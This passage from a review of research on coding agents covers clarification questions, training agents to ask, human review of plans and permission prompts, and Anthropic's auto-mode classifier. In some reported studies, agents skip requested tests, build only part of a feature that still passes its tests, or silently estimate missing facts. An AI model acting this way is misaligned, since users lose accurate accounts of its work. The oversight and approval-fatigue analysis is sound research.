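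Asking more questions can stop helping partly because the user can't answer many of them. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the share of questions that the simulated user could answer fell. Once an agent has asked the few questions the user can answer, the rest mostly add text to its context. This is only a correlation, though, and harder issues may also prompt more questions.

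The number of exchanges matters as well as the number of questions. In *ClarEval* conversations where a script supplied the user's replies, OpenAI's GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical requirements and needed an average of 1.5 turns for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed an average of 2.4 turns for each. Li, Wu and Chang found that GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail, waited for the reply, and only then identified another detail it needed.

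An average over recovered facts can make a poor questioner look efficient. The Aider agent needed only 1.6 turns but recovered just 40% of the requirements. To correct for this, *ClarEval* also gives each recovered fact a credit of

1 / log₂(*turn* + 1),

which is 1 for a fact recovered in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Facts the agent never recovers earn nothing. GPT5-Coder scored 0.72, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.37 and Aider 0.29.

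This score favours a batch of questions over a one-at-a-time interview such as grill-me, even when the first answer would have made half the batch unnecessary.

Agents also have to use what they learn. On some issues in *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked which file to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for the file anyway. It averaged about six questions per issue, roughly 50% more than Claude Sonnet 4, but got only slightly more information.

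Newer models still misunderstand some of the client's answers or fail to act on them. Li and colleagues tested nine models on the freelance jobs, and after each interview quizzed a separate copy of the agent on the client's requirements. The copy had the same conversation but did no coding, so the quiz couldn't give hints to the agent doing the job. Even when the client had explained a requirement in full, agents got it wrong in 3% to 6% of cases and partly right in another 2% to 15%. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly in the quiz but failed to implement it.

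The larger problem was that agents stopped asking questions too early. When they stopped, the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the requirements hidden at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, met 88.5% of the individual requirements but got everything right on only 67% of the jobs.

### Training an agent to ask

A prompt can make an agent ask more often, but it doesn't reliably make the questions better. To train an agent to ask better questions, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig built a reward from qualities that a model can judge by reading the questions and the issue. They thought that rewarding questions when the task then succeeds would take too much compute, because every set of questions would need a complete attempt at the fix, with up to 30 steps.

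They began with Qwen3 8B, a small model, and trained it on 3,000 examples of incomplete issues with suitable questions. After this it often asked about things the issue already contained, or reused the same general questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several sets of questions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another model scored each set in four stages:

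1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that aren't near-copies of each other or of questions about other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the user could answer from the complete issue.
4. Relevance is the average importance of the questions, based on the Shapley weights.

A set of questions gets no reward if it falls below the threshold at any stage. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the four scores. Suppose the model asks four questions and none are redundant, so the non-redundancy score is 1. One is a stock question, so diversity is 0.75, and one asks for something the user can't know, so answerability is also 0.75. If relevance is 0.6, the reward is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.775.

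The order matters because a question that the issue already answers is always answerable. Without the first stage, the model could score well in the third by asking about what it had just read.

Questions from the trained model, called CLARITI, raised the agent's success on 250 issues from 22.4% to 36.8%, closing 75% of the gap. GPT-5's questions raised it to 35.6%, a difference of only three issues. CLARITI's real improvement over GPT-5 was that the user had fewer questions to answer, an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1. CLARITI used 26% of its questions to ask for error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

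Success was 32.0% with the relevance stage removed and 24.4% with the answerability stage removed. The second result is only two points above asking no questions, which suggests that the questions in that version were mostly useless, though the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent. Answerability may not explain the drop, because questions from GPT-5 nano, a smaller OpenAI model, had almost the same answerability score as that version (0.339 against 0.341) but brought success to 29.6%.

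*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does train on results, using tasks that take fewer resources to run, such as booking travel and handling customer requests. In one example, a traveller has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive can settle the choice, while asking which airline they like may reveal something about them but can't help them choose.

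Training repeats these steps:

1. Stop at a point in a conversation where the agent could ask something, and list the possible subjects, such as the budget or the arrival time.
2. Let the agent continue several times in its own way. From the same point, with the same simulated user and hidden goal, insert a question about one subject and its answer, then let the agent continue.
3. Subtract the average score without the inserted question from the average score with it.
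4. Train a small model, the controller, to predict this difference from the conversation alone.
5. Train the agent to favour the continuations that scored better than its usual ones.
6. At each new point, use the controller to help choose one question to test. If there are others, pick a second without its help, in case the controller undervalues it. Correct the training for this uneven selection.

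Suppose the agent scores 0.4 and 0.6 without asking a question, for an average of 0.5. If it scores 0.9 after asking about the arrival time and 0.5 after asking about the airline, the first question has a value of 0.4 and the second has a value of zero. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value, and the agent asks it only if that value is above zero.

The value of a question changes during training, rising as the agent learns to use answers and falling as it learns to manage without them. The researchers therefore keep measuring that value with the updated agent. When they stopped updating the controller after its first round, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

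With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. On three sets of customer-service tasks, it led by 0.8 to 2.5 points, which was often within the variation between training runs. The trained agent still scored 59.5% without the controller on travel planning, so it had learned to ask better questions itself.

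Nobody has shown that this works for software. The method needs many continuations from the same point, which takes seconds for a travel booking and perhaps an hour for a coding task. It also starts from a fixed way of listing the subjects. In an unfamiliar codebase, the hardest part may be working out that two servers share the load and that someone should therefore ask about consistency.

### Simulated users and artificial gaps

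Simulated users reply at once and never get annoyed, but a real developer who gets six questions about a small fix may answer the last three carelessly. Most of these experiments also measure only whether the task succeeds and don't account for the user's time.

The cost model gives a rough limit on how long each question can take before asking stops being worthwhile. GPT-5's questions raised success by 13.2 percentage points. If a failed fix takes up 90 minutes of the user's time, that gain saves about 12 minutes per issue on average, so its five questions are worthwhile only if each takes less than about two minutes and 20 seconds, including the interruption. CLARITI's three questions would still be worthwhile at more than four minutes each.

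The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* could also tell the agent which files to change, which the person who reported the bug might not know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of issues when it had asked for file locations and 38% when it hadn't. But it asked for them on only 9% of issues, and those may have been easier.

Simulated users make mistakes too. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model reviewed the simulated user's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and just over half of those were wrong. Most of the other experiments had no such reviewer, so some of their agents may have failed because they relied on a wrong answer.

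The gaps in these requests are artificial. Real vague issues contain more code, error messages and half-finished thoughts than the *Ambig-SWE* summaries, so an agent may gain less from asking about them. Still, two experts who compared 50 of the *ClarEval* requests with real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow rated them almost equally natural, at 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5.

But natural wording doesn't show that researchers removed what people actually leave out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people leave out when they use research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The study followed three junior researchers for two weeks and compared their first requests with their final versions. In 176 cases the later version contained new information, most often the scope of the question (45%), a precise term (37%) or a preference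 about the answer (33%). The sample is small and software requests may differ, but the results suggest that some users discover what they want only after seeing a first answer, while a simulated user knows it from the start.

An agent could also find some of the missing facts in the code. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the project first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, even about details the code would have shown. A benchmark that gives equal credit for every recovered fact can score both approaches the same, though exploring first takes less of the user's time.

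One of the flaws may instead understate the benefit of asking. Qwen 3 Coder filled some gaps using prior knowledge of the public SWE-bench issues, so questions might help more on private code.

### Asking before the work or during it

Li and colleagues compared two workflows on the 100 freelance jobs. In one, the agent had to finish its questions before writing any code. In the other, it could switch between asking and coding without limit.

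| | Questions first | Questions at any time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, jobs passed | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, quiz score | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, jobs passed | 39% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, quiz score | 73.2% | 50.9% |

There were 30 jobs that GPT-5.6 Luna passed only when it asked first, and 7 that it passed only when it could ask at any time. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the counts were 29 and 3. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

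The agents that could ask questions for longer showed less understanding on the quiz. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused their old assumptions with the client's later answers. Alternatively, an agent that can always ask later may start coding too early and then have no reason to question what it has written. Either way, a compulsory pause for questions seems to help weaker agents. The two models were among the lowest-scoring of the nine, and a stronger one might cope better with answers that arrive midway.

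Asking first can't uncover every requirement. In the real conversations behind these jobs, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The benchmark also favours asking early because it fixes the requirements in advance, while a real client may learn something from a half-built program and change the request.

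Some questions are also useless if the agent asks them too late. *AM-Bench* counts a run as non-compliant if the agent opens a forbidden file and then asks whether it was allowed to. The same applies to an agent that caches the account pages, deploys the code and then asks whether the pages contain private data.

For the caching task, these results favour reading the project first, then asking a few questions together before the first edit, such as how old a price may be, whether the service may depend on Redis, and which endpoints return private data if the code doesn't make that clear. After that, the agent should interrupt only if it finds something that contradicts an answer or is about to do something it can't undo. If the user then changes the limit from 60 seconds to five, the agent should update the plan and check the code it has already written, including any tests, for the old number.

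## Experiments on people who review plans and actions

The experiments so far give no estimate of *r*, the chance that a person who reads a wrong plan notices the error. Several research groups have shown people plans, commands or finished work containing errors, and people usually missed most of them. Only one experiment had programmers review a coding agent's plans, and the researchers didn't plant any errors in them.

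### When a plausible plan is wrong

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited through Prolific supervised an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The assistant performed six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting alarms. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action.

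About half of the participants could edit the plan before it ran. Independently of that, about half could correct each action as it came up. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both trades under one main step, so the assistant made the first trade and skipped the second. The second flawed plan left out a search for a credit card's full number, and the third ended with a step that matched none of the available actions.

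Averaged over the tasks, the people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their trust had almost no relation to whether a plan was sound. In the currency task, 80% to 89% of them trusted a plan that never worked. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

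The measure is harsh in places. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the assistant completed the task in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting that plan was reasonable. To spot the flaw in the currency plan, participants had to remember from the tutorial that each main step becomes one action, which is more like finding a syntax error than noticing that Redis is the wrong choice.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. In the currency task, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that were already correct. When the assistant carried out the alarm task without further help, it succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time with plans that people could edit. Across all six tasks, editing made no significant difference to success, but it made the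 work more demanding and frustrating and lowered people's confidence in the plans. The simple cost model would need another term to account for reviewers who break sound plans.

Letting people correct the assistant's actions as it worked helped with a problem that no plan review could have caught. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually then chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when it worked alone and 22% to 23% of the time when people could step in.

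### What people change in a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, an agent that works mainly in a web browser. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its steps in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes in chat, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. An "action guard" separately asks for permission before actions that may be irreversible. Developers mark some kinds of action as always or never irreversible, and a model judges the rest.

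The agent's success rate on 162 general-assistant questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when it worked with a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan. Plan review can't explain the whole gain, because the simulated user could also help during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Seven edited plans, usually to add a personal preference. Changing the cache expiry from 60 seconds to five is the same kind of edit, and the agent can't make it alone. Another participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" even though they didn't yet have a clear idea of how the system worked. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new version of a plan after requesting a change.

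*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports errors from what appear to be the same sessions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent made the estimate while carrying out the task, so the plan wouldn't have shown it.

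The researchers then had 12 people judge finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable, and a list of planned steps encourages the same mistake. A later version based on requirements and assumptions helped another 12 people find errors faster, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

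*Waypoint* is the experiment with programmers. Its 16 participants, most with five years' professional experience or less, planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager they had never seen. The features were a trash folder from which users could restore bookmarks and manual ordering of lists. Each participant planned one feature in the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, a tool that marks the assumptions, decisions and tests in a plan so that the reader can comment on each one.

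| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Checkable requests that the agent later followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

In seven of the 32 sessions, the programmer accepted the plan without any substantive comment. Programmers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plans, but they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz was too short to detect a small difference, but the result suggests that people can feel more willing to approve a plan without understanding it much better.

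The last row of the table partly shows whether a person's corrections reach the code. Of the seven requests that agents ignored after planning in the built-in modes, six concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Agents more often followed requests to change the software itself. A user who replaces Redis in the plan can therefore be fairly optimistic that the change will reach the code, but one who adds "run the full test suite at the end" has more reason to check that the agent did so.

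The reviews didn't affect whether the features passed the researchers' tests, because all 32 implementations passed, as did all 16 made without a plan. But the tests missed some failures. In one run, the agent built only the server part, without the planned web and mobile changes, and its code still passed every test.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly measured how often people catch a planted danger in a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to approve or reject the agent's actions in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed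 text was different.

Anthropic also ran the same commands past the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have added only six catches to the classifier's 937. Neither stopped the other 110.

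The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest experimental evidence of approval fatigue among people using coding agents. But fatigue explains only a small part of the overall failure, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

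Some of the decline may have causes other than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to change the prompt. Testers who click through prompts quickly may see more of them in a session, so those tested after 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Hurry can also be mistaken for fatigue. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

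The setting probably lowered the catch rate too. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, and a paid tester has little reason to care if a command wipes a disposable project. Developers working on their own company's database might check commands more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the net bias is hard to judge.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every dangerous command, so a complete comparison would also need the number of safe commands each side stopped. But a gap of 800 to 6 is too large to be due to chance, and the classifier is very likely better at this job. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems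 themselves. That advice makes most sense if people pay much more attention to a single important change than to their fiftieth prompt.

There is some evidence that attention can recover. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with Python skills check an agent's finished code. Some of it contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw the results of their first three solutions. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

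A visible failure also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Overall, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed it.

### Reviewing a plan and approving a command

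These experiments measured different things, so their catch rates aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they judged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 127 members of the public who couldn't edit plans | Plans for everyday tasks | Distrusted about 13% of flawed plans, and as many correct ones |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a technology company | An agent's answers | 39% to 65%, depending on the summary |
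| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with Python skills | Finished code | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| *Waypoint* | 16 programmers | Coding agents' plans | Not measured |

A permission prompt is short, frequent and about one action. A dangerous command can often be recognised from its text, for example because it deletes a database. A plan is longer and rarer, and its text alone can't show whether it matches what the reader wants. The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be used as the value of *r* for plans. The value might be higher, because a user who has asked for a plan expects to judge it, or lower, because the error may be one line among forty. In real use, people reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they treat the two differently.

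The classifier's 89% doesn't carry over to plan approval either, because the classifier checks for harm and scope, not whether a design suits the user. An agent can therefore replace permission prompts with a classifier and still keep plan approval.

Overconfidence probably carries over between kinds of review. People trusted plausible work in plans, web research and code, and their confidence was weak evidence that they had checked it well. Frequent permission prompts may also reduce attention to plans. One of ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* said that repeated confirmations had trained them to keep pressing Enter instead of discussing the plan. Six of the ten described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. One of those six spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is reasonable if the work is easy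 to redo. Another skipped a section of a plan and later lost about 30 minutes during deployment.

The review times from *Waypoint* show how high *r* would need to be for a review to save time overall. Under the earlier illustrative figures of a 30% chance that the approach is wrong and 90 minutes of rework, a reader who caught every wrong approach would save 27 minutes on average, before subtracting review time. An 8.2-minute review therefore saves time if the reader catches at least 30% of wrong approaches, and an 18-minute review if they catch at least 67%. The real thresholds are somewhat lower, because the programmer could have done something else while the agent revised the plan, which took up part of the review time. At a catch rate of 13%, neither review would save time.

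No experiment has measured how often programmers catch a flawed plan from a coding agent. Other recent studies with human reviewers also concern actions rather than plans. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on whether to approve an agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant.

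To measure *r* for plans, researchers would have to plant a realistic mistake in plans for code that the programmers know well. For example, a plan could add an account page to the list of endpoints to cache. The researchers would also need to show the same programmers sound plans, to count false alarms, and vary how many plans each person had already approved that day.

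## Usage records, field observation and surveys

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of its permission prompts. Unlike the experimental results, these percentages come from people working on their own projects. They still can't be used as estimates of *r*, because nobody checked which plans were wrong.

The rates also apply to very different numbers of decisions, so users may stop more actions than plans overall. In a session with one plan and 40 permission prompts, a user would reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.2 actions.

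### Why people reject more plans than actions

Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than permission prompts. This is plausible because plans appear far less often, but other differences between the two could also explain the gap.

Many people enter plan mode because they want to discuss the approach, so they are ready to object. The two rates may also come from partly different groups of users, because a session that bypasses permission checks produces almost no permission prompts but still shows the approval screen for a plan.

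The only refusal on that screen is "No, keep planning", so a user who likes the caching plan but wants five seconds instead of 60 has to choose that option or edit the plan by hand. Anthropic presumably counts each such request as a rejection and the revised plan as a new one. If users eventually approve every plan, a 39% rejection rate means about 64 rejections for every 100 plans they finally approve (0.39 / 0.61). That could be one small change to each of 64 plans, or about three rounds of changes to each of 20. Nobody abandons an approach in either case. Programmers in the *Waypoint* experiment similarly commented on most of their plans. But if a user opens the plan in an editor, replaces Redis and then approves it, Anthropic probably counts that as an approval.

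Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. The caching plan contains several choices the user may have a view on, while a command to run the tests contains almost none, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would reject more plans. For the same reason, the 97% approval rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that people click without reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox approves about 99% of them. The experiment in which testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

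The cost model shows how little a rejection rate reveals about the reader. If *f* is the share of sound plans that a user rejects, the overall rejection rate is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If half of all plans are wrong, a reader who rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 8% of the sound ones rejects 39% of plans overall. Useless reviews that reject 39% of plans at random would produce the same rejection rate.

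Each explanation would need different data to test it.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| People read plans more carefully | Time spent on each screen, and whether a person rejects fewer plans after seeing many |
| People who use plan mode expect to object | Both rates for the same users, and separate rates for sessions in which the agent or a project setting started plan mode |
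| Most rejections are refinements | What users typed after "No, keep planning", and how the approved plan differs from the rejected one |
| Plans are wrong more often | Independent grades for a random sample of plans and commands, based on what each user wanted |

Anthropic's logs probably contain most of this data, except the independent grades. Until someone publishes it, the safest reading is that people often change plans at the approval screen, though how often they catch a serious mistake there is still unknown.

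### How users avoid permission prompts

Many Claude Code users had stopped answering permission prompts well before auto mode became the default. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run in isolated containers, where a bad command can do little damage.

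About half of active command-line users (49.5%) had created at least one rule that lets shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

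Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of staff had rules allowing every command that begins with "python". They also give an illustrative example of how many prompts a reviewing model can remove. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the rejected cases and stopped for a person in the other three. By April 2026, most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app came from sessions with the reviewing model turned on.

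A user who skips all permission prompts can still review plans. Anthropic's documentation says that in a Claude Code session started with bypass permissions enabled, the first approval option on the plan screen switches the session to bypassing permissions. The plan may then be the only thing the user approves before the agent finishes.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview for customers on its Team plan. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes the mode as a safer alternative to bypassing permissions for people who want to start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

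By August, Anthropic had concluded that few people review prompts that carefully. On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise, API and cloud-provider users still had to turn it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same three plans. Auto mode has since become the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider.

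There are exceptions. According to Anthropic, people who had set a different default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, and so do unattended runs with no mode set, as of Claude Code 2.1.302.

This history makes the 3% rejection rate hard to compare with figures from other dates. When auto mode was new, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, so the rejection rate had more than halved by August. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed. Since the default changed, the people who still see ordinary permission prompts are increasingly those who chose to, and their rejection rate could be much higher.

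The same self-selection affects a productivity figure that Anthropic cites for the change. People on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but early adopters of a mode for long unattended runs were probably heavy users already.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database and 10 meaning irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

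Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose Manual mode and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The system might flag more auto sessions if they are longer, or if a blocked command is enough to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or what share of them it flagged.

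Users also chose their own mode. A developer might use auto mode for a side project and switch to manual approval before touching a production database, which is roughly what Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then include more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed them. The sample is also limited to accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, and companies with confidential code may be less likely to agree.

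In Manual mode, a command can run without a person seeing it. For example, a rule that allows all Python commands lets them run without a prompt, while auto mode ignores such broad rules and has a classifier check the commands. Part of the difference between the modes may come from comparing a classifier with no review at all. The comparison is still useful for choosing a default, because people do use these rules in Manual mode, but it is weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

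The grading could also favour auto mode, because one model graded the harm after another had chosen what to block. If both miss the same kind of damage, it is neither blocked nor counted as harm.

The result agrees with the experiment on planted commands, so auto mode probably prevents more serious harm than typical manual approval, though the size of the effect is much less certain. The change of default would be a better test, because many people switched in August without choosing to. Anthropic could compare all of these users' sessions from just before and after the switch, flagged or not, with those of Enterprise customers who hadn't switched yet.

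### Experience, interruptions and questions

People also change how they supervise an agent as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

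Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the increase in interruptions may replace objections that people would otherwise have made at a permission prompt. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, so the user can still have a cache moved out of the wrong file but is too late to stop the agent from emptying the Redis store.

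The figures on approval and interruptions by experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual and may have preferred fewer approval steps from the start.

The study's turn lengths also suggest how much work a plan could protect. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and reading a plan for a turn that short would often take longer than redoing the work. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though it fell somewhat afterwards. Long turns are better candidates for a plan, but one small mistake in a short turn can also affect everything the agent does later.

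Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped in 500,000 cases and why people interrupted it in another 500,000, then listed the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
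| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Missing context and corrections account for about a third of the interruptions. A good question or plan might have revealed some of that information before the work began, although some of it probably became relevant only after the agent made a mistake. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and that plan mode may affect how often it stops. The figures also predate auto mode, which encourages Claude to ask fewer questions, so Claude may now stop less often on the same tasks.

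### Who does the planning

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions within a session. A model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

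The 70% figure depends on how the model attributes a choice that Claude proposes and the user only approves. If a user accepts a plan that includes Redis, the transcript shows that they consented but may not show that they considered any alternatives.

Claude took about 16 actions after each prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. People who leave the approach to the agent therefore tend to let it work longer before they look, so a bad approach can affect more of the code.

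When a model rated the user a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests. For users rated intermediate or better, the rate ranged from 28% to 33%. The ratings were based partly on how precise users' directions were, so the gap may reflect the benefit of a clear request as much as the benefit of knowing the subject.

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years' experience as they planned and worked on tasks of their own choice. The sessions took place between August and October 2025 and lasted 45 minutes each, followed by interviews. The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers.

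Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new. Eight of them wrote the plan themselves, one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it, and only two revised a plan the agent had drafted, which is the situation plan modes were designed for. Two developers had plans of 70 and 71 steps, both made with agents, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The median across the whole group was 1.8 steps per prompt. That caution fits the later finding that agents rarely keep long plans intact.

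Nine developers, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of those three rejected libraries that the agent wanted to install. Similarly, someone who had never used Redis could still refuse to let the agent add it for the cache.

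The survey answers suggest that these developers trusted agents to follow plans more than to write them. Huang and colleagues sorted the tasks that people mentioned in open-ended answers by whether they considered agents suitable:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| High-level planning, such as system architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Writing a plan for one feature | 6 | 3 |
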